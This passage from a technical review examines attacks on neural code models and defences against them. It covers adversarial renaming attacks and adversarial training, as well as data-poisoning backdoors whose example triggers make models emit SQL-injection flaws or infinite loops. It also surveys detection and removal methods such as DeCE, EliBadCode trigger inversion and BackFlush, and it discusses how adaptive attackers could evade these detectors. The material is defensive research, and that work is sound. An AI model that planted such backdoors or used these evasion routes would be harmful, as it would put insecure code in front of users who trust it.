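The search takes a lot of computation because the number of possible combinations of edits grows so quickly. If a function has five variables and the attacker can pick each new name from 10,000 words, there are about $10^{20}$ ways to rename all five. Inserting statements or rewriting loops adds even more possibilities. Ramakrishnan and colleagues show that in general the search is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

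Gradients don't shorten the search as they do for images. A code model's gradient applies to embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, and a small step away from the vector for a variable name such as `nbits` doesn't reach the vector for another name. Gradients are also limited for models that take syntax trees as input, because inserting a statement changes the shape of the tree, and a gradient computed on the original program has no entries for the new part.

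### Four ways to search

Before training, Ramakrishnan and colleagues apply transformations to each program but leave the details open, which gives a set of program sketches. A sketch might contain the statement `int HOLE = 0;`, where `HOLE` can be any unused name. During training, they only have to search for words to fill the holes. Because the sketch already has its final shape, the gradient at the hole is well defined, and they can use it to find the words that would raise the loss most. To keep the number of sketches manageable, they trained against one transformation at a time ($k = 1$) and then tested against sequences of five.

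CARROT, a 2022 method, attacks the model at intervals during training and adds the successful adversarial examples to the training set. According to Chen and colleagues, this training improved robustness 5.3-fold on average across function classification, clone detection and defect prediction. Training on examples from MHM, an earlier attack that samples new names at random and keeps the promising ones, improved robustness 1.7-fold.

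Gao and colleagues' EverI (2023), as Chen and colleagues describe it, builds the set of all programs reachable from the original through the permitted transformations and trains on the one with the highest loss. This is feasible for some transformations. A function with ten comparisons has only 1,024 versions if the attacker can only swap `a > b` for `b < a`. With free renaming, the set is far too large to build, so EverI falls back on a wider and deeper tree search. In Gao and colleagues' tests, EverI beat standard adversarial training against attacks made of discrete edits. In *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (2021), a search that chooses both where to edit and what to insert produced stronger attacks and, when used for training, likewise produced more robust models.

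The fourth approach gives up on producing real programs. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, add small vectors directly to the embeddings. Their method, SPACE, works as follows:

1. Find the identifiers in the function and give each one a perturbation $\delta_i$, starting at zero.
2. Add $\delta_i$ to the embedding at every place where identifier $i$ occurs. Leave keywords and punctuation alone.
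3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each $\delta_i$ and take a step uphill, then shrink $\delta_i$ if its length exceeds a limit $\epsilon$:

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \Pi_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \epsilon}\left(\delta_i + \eta\, \frac{\nabla_{\delta_i} L}{\lVert \nabla_{\delta_i} L \rVert}\right)$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $K$ times, average the gradients for the model's weights along the way, and update the weights once.

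Applying the same perturbation to every occurrence of a name imitates consistent renaming, and leaving keywords unperturbed avoids edits that would correspond to a different program. However, the perturbed vectors don't match any actual name. SPACE trains the model to tolerate small changes to the vector for `nbits`, but an attacker can rename the variable to `mp3`, whose vector may lie well outside the limit.

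The training still helped. The table shows results for GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT, on defect detection. The attack is ALERT, which uses a language model to propose natural-looking names and a genetic algorithm to combine them. ASR here is the share of correctly classified functions that the attack makes the model misclassify, so the last column is clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the ASR.

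| Training | Clean accuracy | ASR | Still correct under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 64.1% | 77.0% | 14.8% |
| Extra copies with random code transformations | 63.5% | 75.9% | 15.3% |
| Worst-case perturbation of all tokens | 64.5% | 73.5% | 17.1% |
| Random perturbation of identifiers | 65.1% | 69.5% | 19.8% |
| SPACE | 66.1% | 65.9% | 22.6% |

Randomly perturbing identifiers, without searching for the worst case, accounts for two-thirds of SPACE's reduction in attack success rate (45% for MHM attacks). Restricting the perturbation to identifiers mattered at least as much as optimising it.

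The best model in the table scores only 22.6% in the last column. On any task with two labels, a program that always gives the more common one is right at least half the time, and renaming can't change its answer. SPACE made these attacks somewhat less successful, but nobody could rely on the resulting detector if attackers chose the names.

### Which choices mattered

These studies used different models, tasks and attacks, so their results don't show which design is best. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A comparative study of adversarial training methods for neural models*, ran five schemes on the same two tasks. One was summarising functions with code2seq, the other identifying a program's author. Chen and colleagues summarise the findings. The five schemes were:

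- direct mixing, which adds adversarial examples to the training set
- composite loss, which scores clean and edited examples with separate terms and adds them up
- adversarial fine-tuning, which starts from a normally trained model and continues on adversarial examples
- min-max, which searches for the worst version of each example as training goes on
- min-max with a composite loss.

The clearest result is that training on adversarial examples, which fool a model, made models much more robust than training on merely transformed code. The random-transformation row in the SPACE table fits this. The 2022 version of *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* also reports that robust training beat plain data augmentation in every evaluation.

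The kinds of transformation used to make the examples also correlated strongly with the final robustness. For the min-max schemes, robustness depended on how often the training procedure regenerated the edited code, so a defender can trade longer training for more robustness. A composite loss made min-max training more robust, but schemes closer to data augmentation were more robust with an ordinary loss. No single way of obtaining examples was best on both tasks.

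Adversarial fine-tuning, surprisingly, matched direct mixing on robustness and took less time than training from scratch. It needed only a few epochs (passes through the training data), and more did not help. This is probably the most useful finding for current practice, since hardly any team trains a large model from scratch. But both models in the comparison were small and predate today's language models.

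Published adversarial-training results for code models with tens of billions of parameters are hard to find. Chen and colleagues list five defences that change the training examples, and none of them used a model newer than CodeT5+, from 2023. Another defence in their list covers GPT-4 and Claude 2, but it changes the prompt, not the model. Work on small models has continued. *A Causal Learning Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Source Code Models* (2025), for instance, attributes part of the weakness to features that correlate with the label without causing it, and tries to train models that don't use them. Larger models may rely less on names to begin with, in which case adversarial training would help them less. They may also be able to learn the invariance with less loss of accuracy. Adversarial fine-tuning of a large open-weight model would be a feasible way to test both possibilities.

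### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Studies disagree about whether adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean code. Li and colleagues write that two earlier attempts failed to maintain it, one by Bielik and Vechev and the other by Yefet, Alon and Yahav in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019). Their own method, SPACE, raised clean accuracy on defect detection, code search and question answering. *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (2020), which introduced MHM, also reports that adversarial training improved ordinary performance, and in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments the clean F1 score mostly rose. Results also differed between models in the SPACE experiments, where adding transformed copies raised CodeBERT's clean accuracy by 1.2 points and lowered GraphCodeBERT's by 0.6.

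Some of these differences may be noise. With a test set of 2,700 functions, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so GraphCodeBERT's two-point gain from SPACE is only suggestive.

Training a model to resist renaming can be expected to lower its accuracy in some cases and raise it in others. Suppose the best detector that reads only a program's structure is right 60% of the time, and the best one that also reads names is right 66% of the time. If no renaming can change a model's answer, the model gets no information from names and can't be right more than 60% of the time. In this example, complete robustness to renaming therefore lowers the best possible accuracy by six percentage points. A small amount of perturbation during training can still help, because it stops the model from memorising the particular names in a small training set.

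This would explain much of the disagreement. Bielik and Vechev's models predict types, and Yefet and colleagues' models predict method names and detect certain bugs. Names are very informative for such tasks. For example, a variable called `count` is very likely an integer. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' task also depends on names, but their training changed only one thing at a time and left the other names in place. SPACE is still far from complete robustness, so its gain in clean accuracy is weak evidence of how complete robustness would affect clean accuracy. No study seems to have plotted clean accuracy against robust accuracy for one model while gradually allowing more edits. Such a curve would do more to resolve the disagreement than another pair of accuracy figures.

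The extra computation that adversarial training requires is less disputed. SPACE runs the model forwards and backwards $K$ times per batch, compared with once in ordinary training, and methods that produce real programs must also transform and parse them. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* reports that rewriting programs into a standard form gave 45% higher robust accuracy than adversarial training and ran over 40 times faster. Authorship attribution is a special case because the attacker disguises style, which normalization removes.

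### Edits the training never covered

The objective covers only the transformations in $T_k$. Li, Huang and colleagues found a correlation between kinds of transformation and robustness, which suggests that this restriction limits the model's robustness. They recommend training on a wide variety of transformations, which makes the search require more computation.

SPACE offers some evidence of transfer. Li and colleagues built a second test set for code search from the three most damaging transformations in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments. CodeBERT's mean reciprocal rank (100 means that the right snippet always comes first) fell from 69.3 to 63.8 on this set, while the score of the version trained with SPACE fell only from 70.2 to 68.3. But the transformed test set was the same for every model, and nobody searched for the edits that hurt SPACE most, so the test measures robustness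 to unusual code more than robustness to an attacker.

Another option is to let the model decline to answer. Bielik and Vechev count a prediction as safe if it is either correct or an abstention. In the same spirit, Bui and Yu (2021), in *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*, add a second term to the loss. It uses an energy score computed from the model's raw outputs $f_i(x)$,

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$$

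and pushes this score down for the training data and up for unrelated code collected from public repositories. A high score at run time then signals unfamiliar code. They report better resistance to transformed programs as well as better detection of unfamiliar ones. (The margins printed in the paper would leave energies between −15 and −3 unpenalised for both kinds of code, so the two settings were probably swapped in print.) Abstaining suits a detector that can pass hard cases to a person. It gives the attacker a new option, however, which is to make the detector abstain so often that people stop checking.

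### DeCE: a loss that learns triggers slowly

Adversarial training assumes that the labels are right. Poisoned data breaks that assumption, so in-training defences against backdoors need a different approach. To see how backdoors form, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, fine-tuned models on poisoned data and measured the attack success rate (ASR) after every epoch. At first the models wrote ordinary code whether or not the trigger was present, but within a few epochs the ASR jumped. On one dataset it reached nearly 90% by the third epoch, while the quality of the output on clean inputs stayed roughly level. Researchers call this early learning, in which a model learns the common patterns in its data before the rare ones.

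Stopping early would exploit this, but the defender can't see the ASR and so doesn't know when to stop. DeCE, which stands for deceptive cross-entropy, changes the loss instead. Ordinary cross-entropy compares the probabilities $p$ that the model gives to each possible next token with the correct answer $y$, and charges $-\log p$ for the correct token. DeCE makes two changes:

$$y' = (1 - \epsilon)\,y + \frac{\epsilon}{V}, \qquad p' = \alpha^{e}\, p + (1 - \alpha^{e})\, y'$$

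The first is label smoothing, which moves a small share $\epsilon$ of the target away from the correct token and spreads it over the whole vocabulary of $V$ tokens. The second, which is the deceptive part, blends the model's prediction with the target and scores the blend $p'$ as though it were the model's own prediction. Since $\alpha$ is slightly below 1 (0.99 by default) and $e$ is the epoch number, the blend contains more of the target as training goes on. When the model gives a planted token almost no probability, the blend hides part of the error, so the loss does less to correct it.

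Yang and colleagues explain the effect through the gradient of the loss with respect to $p$. Under cross-entropy this is $-1/p$, whose size grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. DeCE caps its size at $\alpha^e/(1-\alpha^e)$, which is 99 in epoch 1 and about 4.5 in epoch 20.

This explanation is incomplete. Before the gradient reaches the model's weights, it passes through the softmax function that produces the probabilities, which multiplies it by $p(1-p)$. The pull of cross-entropy on the correct token's raw score is then $1-p$, which never exceeds 1. DeCE's pull, leaving label smoothing aside, is

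$$\frac{\alpha^e\, p\,(1-p)}{\alpha^e p + 1 - \alpha^e}$$

and this falls towards zero for tokens the model finds very unlikely.

| Probability the model gives the target token | Cross-entropy | DeCE, epoch 1 | DeCE, epoch 2 | DeCE, epoch 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (typical clean token) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 0.001 (planted token) | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

So DeCE gives very little weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, almost from the start of training. This fits the code repair results, where DeCE stopped the backdoors even though training lasted only two epochs and the blend contained at most 2% of the answer.

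DeCE should also have the side effect of slowing the learning of unusual but correct lines, such as calls to a company's private library, because the model assigns them low probability, as it does planted lines. Average test-set scores would hardly show this. A better check would be to fine-tune a model on an unfamiliar library with and without DeCE and compare how well it uses the library.

### What DeCE achieved

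Yang and colleagues tested five models on three datasets, two for code generation and one for repair. The attacker wanted generated code to contain an SQL injection flaw, which lets outsiders run their own database commands, and repaired code to contain an infinite loop. The triggers ranged from a single odd word to names adapted to each example. DeCE reduced the ASR to zero in 43 of the 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, and to 0.05% in the other two.

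The next table shows results for the attack that inserts a trigger word several times. The attacker poisoned 80 (5%) of the 1,600 Python tasks in the set. BLEU measures how much the generated code overlaps with a reference answer. CodeLlama was part of a separate test on larger models.

| Model | BLEU, clean data | BLEU / ASR, poisoned data | BLEU / ASR, poisoned data with DeCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
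| CodeBERT (125M parameters) | 60.6 | 56.0 / 57% | 59.4 / 0% |
| GraphCodeBERT (125M) | 63.0 | 57.1 / 81% | 61.2 / 0% |
| CodeGen (350M) | 73.9 | 75.0 / 98% | 74.3 / 0% |
| CodeT5 (220M) | 75.3 | 70.6 / 99% | 70.3 / 0% |
| CodeT5+ (220M) | 76.1 | 72.0 / 98% | 75.3 / 0% |
| CodeLlama (7B) | 73.6 | 74.3 / 99% | 74.4 / 0% |

Across the 45 combinations, DeCE lowered BLEU by at most 3.7 points compared with ordinary training on the same poisoned data. The largest drop was for CodeT5 under an attack that uses sentence structure as its trigger. Generalised cross-entropy, an older loss designed for mislabelled data, did about as well as DeCE in many cases but failed in some. Against dead-code triggers in code repair, it left CodeT5 with an ASR of 91%. A method that deletes suspicious training examples sometimes made attacks more successful. On CodeBERT it raised the ASR from 57% to 94%, and Yang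 and colleagues think this happened because it removed clean examples and so increased the proportion of poisoned ones.

BLEU is a weak measure of whether code works, so a further test on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with unit tests, is more informative. Poisoning reduced the share of problems that CodeLlama solved at the first attempt from 32.9% to 26.8%. With DeCE the share was 31.7%, and the ASR fell from 63% to 1.2%. (The paper gives the poisoning rate for this experiment as 1%, 5% and 10% in different places.)

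The three largest models, with six to seven billion parameters, all date from 2023 or earlier. Backdoors seem to get easier to plant as models improve. When the attacker inserted the trigger word only once, the undefended ASR was 18% for CodeBERT and 97% for CodeT5, on the same 80 poisoned examples. So it matters whether DeCE works on current models. A larger model that fits new patterns in a single epoch might leave DeCE less of an early phase to exploit.

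The ablation, which varies one setting at a time, is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues report that training without label smoothing failed completely, with a BLEU of zero, because the gradient vanished. But in the table above, a typical clean token in epoch 20 still gets about 70% of its usual gradient without any smoothing. The text also swaps the roles of the two settings, describing $\alpha = 1$ as "no label smoothing" when it switches off the blending. The ablation needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the recommended values.

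Yang and colleagues discuss but do not test an attacker who knows about DeCE. They expect the attacker to raise the poisoning rate, which would make the poison easier to notice. The formula suggests another weakness. DeCE suppresses outputs to which the model gives a low probability, and both targets in the experiments were of this kind. If the attacker's target is something programmers often write, such as a call to an outdated encryption function, the model may already give it a probability of 0.3. In epoch 20, the target would then keep 57% of its usual influence on training. Testing DeCE with common insecure patterns as targets would show how much protection remains.

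One of the paper's motivating cases is a small company that uploads its data to a fine-tuning service. Customers generally can't choose the loss function, so the provider would have to adopt DeCE for them.

### Does one defence help against the other attack?

The DeCE experiments include no adversarial examples, and the SPACE experiments include no backdoors. The best available guide to how each method would handle the attack it wasn't tested on is how it changes the training signal.

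Adversarial training could weaken some backdoors. In the earlier example, 210 defective functions were labelled "non-defective", each with a name ending in `_qv`. Once the model has begun to associate `_qv` with that label, the suffix lowers the loss on these functions, so a search for the renaming that raises the loss most would remove it. On functions correctly labelled "defective", the same search would tend to add `_qv`, which would train the model to ignore the suffix. This works only if the search covers the trigger. If the trigger is a style of loop and the training only renames variables, the trigger survives every edit. It may even become more influential, because the model can no longer rely on names and has to use whatever else predicts the label. In either case, the 210 false labels remain in the data.

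Combining adversarial training with DeCE looks more troublesome. Adversarial training finds inputs for which the model gives the correct label a low probability, and DeCE gives little weight to those inputs. If an edit lowers the correct label's probability to 0.001, DeCE cuts the example's influence on training to less than a tenth of its usual value in the first epoch and to less than a hundredth by the twentieth. The probability alone isn't enough to distinguish a planted label from a correct label on a hard example, but the defender can also use a record of which inputs the training procedure edited. The procedure could then apply ordinary cross-entropy to an edited example when the model already gets the unedited version right, and DeCE to everything else.

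A first test would need only four training runs of a CodeBERT-sized defect detector on the same poisoned data: one with neither defence, one with each defence alone, and one with both. Testing each model against the planted trigger and against ALERT would show whether the defences help or hinder each other.

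## Recovering hidden triggers from a trained model

A team that downloads a trained defect detector has only the weights, and perhaps some clean functions, to determine whether the model contains a backdoor. Most methods search for an input that triggers the backdoor. Others look for traces of it in the weights or internal activations.

### Trigger inversion

In trigger inversion, the defender takes each possible output in turn and searches for the tokens that most reliably push clean inputs towards it. For an output $y$ and a candidate trigger $t$, the defender minimises

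$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}(t, y) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D'}\left[L(f_\theta(x \oplus t),\, y)\right]$$

where $D'$ is a small set of clean examples, $x \oplus t$ is an example with the trigger inserted, and $L$ is cross-entropy. A low value means that the same few tokens move most inputs to $y$. The defender then compares the lowest value found for each output and suspects the output that is much easier to reach than the others.

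In the earlier example, names ending in `_qv` make a detector output "non-defective". The defender searches for tokens that change the output for defective functions to "non-defective", and separately for tokens that do the reverse. Suppose the first search raises the probability of its target label to 98% and the second only to 30%. The losses are about 0.02 and 1.2, so the defender suspects that "non-defective" is the backdoor's target label.

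Searching for a hidden trigger minimises much the same loss as searching for adversarial examples. The search can therefore return tokens that mislead the model but that nobody planted, in clean models as well as backdoored ones.

### EliBadCode

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, adapted inversion to code. Their method, EliBadCode, targets triggers hidden in identifiers:

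1. Restrict the vocabulary to tokens that can legally form part of a name. For Java, this reduces CodeBERT's 50,265 tokens to 15,838, which makes the space of five-token triggers about 320 times smaller.
2. Choose where to insert the trigger. EliBadCode masks each identifier in a clean function in turn, measures how much the loss on the correct label changes, and picks the position where it changes least. A planted trigger works almost anywhere, while accidental adversarial names tend to work only where the model is already sensitive.
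3. Search with greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm that other researchers devised to find text that makes chatbots answer harmful requests. EliBadCode starts from five random tokens and uses the gradient to list 64 promising replacements for each. It then builds 64 candidates, each with one token replaced, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It does this 100 times for every label.
4. Run an outlier test on the results to find the suspicious label.
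5. Anchor the trigger. EliBadCode removes each token in turn and keeps only those whose removal changes the loss by more than 0.15.
6. Unlearn the trigger by fine-tuning the model's last layer.

With $\hat{t}$ and $\hat{y}$ for the recovered trigger and label, the unlearning step is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[L(f_\theta(x \oplus \hat{t}),\, \hat{y})\right]$$

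The first term preserves ordinary behaviour, and the second makes the attacker's label less likely when the trigger is present. (Sun and colleagues describe this step in two ways. Their method section gives the triggered functions the attacker's label, as the formula requires, but their experimental setup gives them the correct labels. With two labels both versions push in the same direction, but the subtracted loss has no upper limit, so the formula keeps pushing after the model already gives the right answer.)

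Without the vocabulary filter, the search on CodeBERT missed the trigger and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 100%. Choosing positions didn't change the final result but shortened the search from 52 epochs to 25. Skipping the anchoring step lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, because the model also unlearned harmless tokens that the search had picked up.

### What EliBadCode achieved

The experiments covered three models (CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder), three tasks (defect detection, clone detection and code search) and three attacks, which gave 27 backdoored models. The table averages the results over the three models for the two classification tasks.

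| Attack | Defect detection: ASR | Defect detection: accuracy | Clone detection: ASR | Clone detection: F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodePoisoner (fixed function name) | 99.0% → 0.9% | 64.1% → 63.4% | 100% → 4.7% | 94.2% → 96.7% |
| BadCode (short addition to a name) | 99.8% → 2.6% | 63.8% → 62.6% | 100% → 6.1% | 94.0% → 96.6% |
| AFRAIDOOR (names adapted to each input) | 95.9% → 10.3% | 62.2% → 61.6% | 94.4% → 15.1% | 91.2% → 93.2% |

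The best-known result, from *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models via Trigger Inversion* (2024), is for BadCode on defect detection, where the average ASR fell from 99.76% to 2.64%. In the paper's first version, DBS, an inversion method for text classifiers, only reduced it to 46.38%. Both versions give the loss of accuracy as 0.01%, but the results table shows 1.2 percentage points. The 0.01% in the abstract may have been a proportion of 0.01 misprinted as a percentage.

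An ASR of 2.64% is suspiciously low. Sun and colleagues count every defective function that the model labels "non-defective" once it contains the trigger as a successful attack, including those the model would have missed anyway. In the same group's tests of KillBadCode, an unpoisoned defect detector made this mistake 31% of the time, so a properly repaired model should score roughly 30%. A score near zero suggests that the model has learned to treat the trigger as a sign of a defect, which the subtracted term in the unlearning loss would encourage. DBS's 46.38% is closer to the unpoisoned model's rate, although that average may mix models that DBS repaired with others that it didn't.

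Repairing a model could reverse the trigger's association, so that the model treats the trigger as a sign of a defect. This would do little harm with CodePoisoner's trigger, `testo_init`, because few programmers would write it. It could cause more false alarms with BadCode's trigger, `rb`, which C programmers use to open binary files for reading. Testing the repaired model on non-defective functions that contain the trigger would show how many it wrongly flags.

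The recovered trigger matters, since fine-tuning on the same clean data without it left BadCode's ASR at 96% or more on defect detection. But it doesn't have to be exact. The string recovered for the ten-character trigger `testo_init` was six single-character edits away from it. Backdoors in general language models also respond to inexact triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that fragments of a trigger often activate the backdoor, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words can also activate it.

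EliBadCode repaired code search models less completely. The attack moved snippets from the middle of the ranking to about the top 10%, and EliBadCode moved them back only to about the top 25%.

EliBadCode also needs more clean data to unlearn a trigger than to search for one. The search used 30 examples per class, but unlearning used clean data equal to 10% of the training set, or about 2,200 functions for defect detection. A team that has only downloaded a model may not have that many trusted, labelled functions.

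On six clean models, EliBadCode raised no false alarms, while DBS raised them on half. Six models are too few to rule out a false positive rate as high as 39% at 95% confidence. The outlier test is also poorly suited to tasks with two labels. Sun and colleagues take it from an image defence that measures how far each label's result lies from the median, and two numbers always lie equally far from their median. Comparing the losses with those of several models known to be clean would make more sense for two labels.

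### Where inversion fails

Trigger inversion has to try every possible target, which is easy when there are only two labels. In code search, the target is a word in the query, and DBS couldn't run because there were too many candidates. EliBadCode instead searches for the target word and the trigger together. When a model generates code, the target can be any text, and with a vocabulary the size of CodeBERT's, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token targets.

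*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) avoids this problem by starting from a candidate response. It ranks single tokens by how strongly they produce that response, keeps the best, and extends them one token at a time. It must also exclude or penalise tokens that make the response more likely for legitimate reasons, as `free` can in a defect detector. Longer triggers are harder to recover, even in classifiers. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), one older method scored 10 out of 10 on a one-token trigger in Qwen3-4B but at most 8 out of 30 on a three-token trigger.

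Triggers made of coding style are a worse problem, since no token sequence corresponds to "uses `while` where most people use `for`". *Securing Code Understanding* notes that gradient-based inversion recovers only token triggers and proposes searching over program graphs instead. A simpler option might work for known styles. The defender could replace the insertion $x \oplus t$ with a semantics-preserving transformation $\tau$ and compute

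$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}(\tau, y) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D'}\left[L(f_\theta(\tau(x)),\, y)\right]$$

for every transformation on a list. Ye and colleagues' 25 style patterns and their 300 pairs would give 650 combinations with two labels. On 30 functions each, that is under 20,000 runs of the model with no gradients at all. EliBadCode's search makes 192,000 runs per label, so this scan would be comparatively cheap. It would miss any style outside the list, and the defender would still need clean models for comparison, since an unusual style can shift an honest model's answers as well.

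If a trigger makes a model write insecure code in many different ways, there is no single $y$ to put in the loss. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that works without a known output. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and prompting them with the special markers of their chat format can make them output fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner ranks the fragments by how strongly they dominate the model's attention and how far they narrow its possible answers. It found the backdoor in 36 of 41 backdoored models, and AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports no false positives on 13 clean ones.

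The scanner found working triggers for most of the test models that wrote insecure code. But Microsoft says it works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and that triggers for varied insecure code are harder to find. The scanner also relies on the model generating text, so it can't extract training data from a CodeBERT classifier that only outputs a label.

Finally, searching for triggers takes time and memory. EliBadCode's search took between 23 and 53 minutes, mostly on models with 125 to 220 million parameters, and the researchers' server could hold only 30 clean examples. If search time is proportional to the number of parameters, a search that takes 25 minutes on CodeBERT would take almost a day on a model with seven billion. The largest model that Sun and colleagues repaired was StarCoderBase-1B, where the ASR on defect detection fell to 2.9%.

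They also tested attackers who know about the defence, but only ones who respond by using longer triggers. With triggers of ten tokens instead of five, the ASR after repair rose to 4.8% on defect detection and 9.2% on clone detection. A more serious test would use an attacker who trains the model so that the inversion loss is no lower for the target label than for other labels.

### Traces in weights and activations

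Inspecting the weights directly would avoid the search. Researchers had found that in backdoored image classifiers, the final-layer weights for the attacker's label were visibly shifted towards higher values. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the same shift in backdoored versions of CodeBERT, PLBART, CodeT5 and CodeT5+. They plotted the weights for the two labels and found no shift for either defect detection or clone detection.

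Hussain and colleagues then froze every layer except the final one and trained again, so that the backdoor had to be learned there. With renaming triggers, the attack success rate was above 60%, but the weight distribution still didn't shift. They suggest that large models spread the change over many weights and that code triggers need only small changes. The first explanation can't account for the frozen models, since only one layer changed. The shift may also be missing because a plot of the distribution doesn't show which weight has which value. Swapping the values of two weights could change what the layer responds to without changing the plot.

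Activations were more revealing. *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Neuron Activations* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2024) compared a clean CodeBERT defect detector with a backdoored one whose ASR was 99%. In the backdoored model's lower six layers, triggered functions were scattered among the clean ones, but in the upper six, many of them formed a single cluster. The embeddings that summarise each function formed about five groups, matching the five kinds of trigger. *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Embeddings* (Hussain, Rabin and Alipour, 2024) reports the same grouping in CodeT5, with about six groups for six triggers. Attention weights again showed nothing useful. CodeBERT's weights moved slightly further from their pre-trained values under poisoning than under clean training, while CodeT5's moved less.

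These clusters appear only when the model receives triggered inputs, which a defender doesn't have. A defender could still use them to check a trigger proposed by inversion, by inserting it into clean functions and seeing whether the upper-layer activations collapse into one group. In the experiments, the clean model showed no such collapse on triggered functions, but nobody seems to have tested whether this check can distinguish planted triggers from accidental adversarial names.

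The clusters also suggest that a repair that changes only the last layer could be undone. The layers below would still represent the trigger distinctly, and later fine-tuning might reconnect that representation to the attacker's label. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning an EliBadCode-repaired model on a new clean task and measuring the ASR again.

More recent work on general language models gets further with weights by comparing them with a reference. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the public base model's weights from the suspect's and computes a score $s_w$ for how strongly the difference acts on each token $w$. By itself this score is nearly useless, because even two clean fine-tunes of the same model give similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual the score is among clean fine-tunes:

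$$z_w = \frac{s_w - \mu_w}{\sigma_w}$$

Here $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across the clean fine-tunes. Five such fine-tunes are enough. For the trigger `Quartz ledger:`, `ledger` ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. The method found a correct trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, without running the suspect model.

This method would be straightforward to try on code models, since the base versions of CodeBERT and CodeT5 are public and clean fine-tunes take little compute. It discards short fragments, which could rule out a trigger like `rb`, so that step would need changing. If the trigger were a coding style, there would again be no specific token to recover.

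The method fails against an attacker who knows which score it uses and trains the model to evade it, which can be done without weakening the backdoor. It also doesn't provide a way to repair the model, because resetting all the weights it examines to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%. Khilar also cites TrojAI, a US government research programme, which concluded that weight analysis becomes significantly less effective on large, complex models. Cryptographers have proved that, for some networks, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from every efficient test. Those proofs don't cover an attacker who can only poison fine-tuning data, so methods of this kind could still work in that case.

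### Testing how readily a model accepts a new backdoor

BackFlush uses a different sign of poisoning. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, found that a general language model with a backdoor learns another one more easily than a clean model does. The defender makes up a new trigger and response, starts training both the suspect and a clean reference model on them, and compares the initial losses. The suspect counts as backdoored if

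$$L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{suspect}} > \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. This needs no search over the vocabulary and no guess about the trigger, so in principle it could detect style triggers too.

The evidence so far is limited. Rachapudi and colleagues demonstrated the test on Llama-3.2-1B by planting between one and nine backdoors and then adding another. The gap appeared each time, but the planted backdoors and the new one came from the same pool of triggers and responses. The loss at the first training step also only measures how much probability the model already assigns to the response. A model that has recently learned to produce hateful sentences will assign a higher probability to another hateful sentence, whether or not a trigger is involved. A fair control would be a clean model trained on similar responses without triggers. For code, an experiment could test whether a model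 with a backdoor for SQL injection also starts with a lower loss on an unrelated target, such as an infinite loop.

BackFlush also removes backdoors without identifying them. It trains the suspect model on harmless extra data, then makes it unlearn that data while continuing to train on ordinary examples. The better of its two versions does the unlearning by rotating the model's internal representation of the extra data towards the opposite direction. On Mistral-7B, the ASR fell from 93.6% to 1.0%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose from 5.7 to 6.4 on simple stories. Results on Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B were similar. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses a related idea, planting a known backdoor to remove unknown ones.

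Rachapudi and colleagues compare BackFlush with seven other defences but not with plain fine-tuning on the same ordinary examples, so it isn't clear how much the extra data contributes. EliBadCode's experiments included that control, and plain fine-tuning barely helped. Running the same control for BackFlush on a backdoored code model would be a first test that needs little compute.

### What interpretability would have to deliver

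Ideally, a defender could recover both the trigger and the mechanism that acts on it from the model's internals. Researchers have come closest when they already knew the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) planted triggers that made language models with one and eight billion parameters switch from English to French or German. It then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the language switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

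Before using a feature that detects the trigger to repair a model, the defender has to show that removing the feature stops the bad behaviour and leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged.

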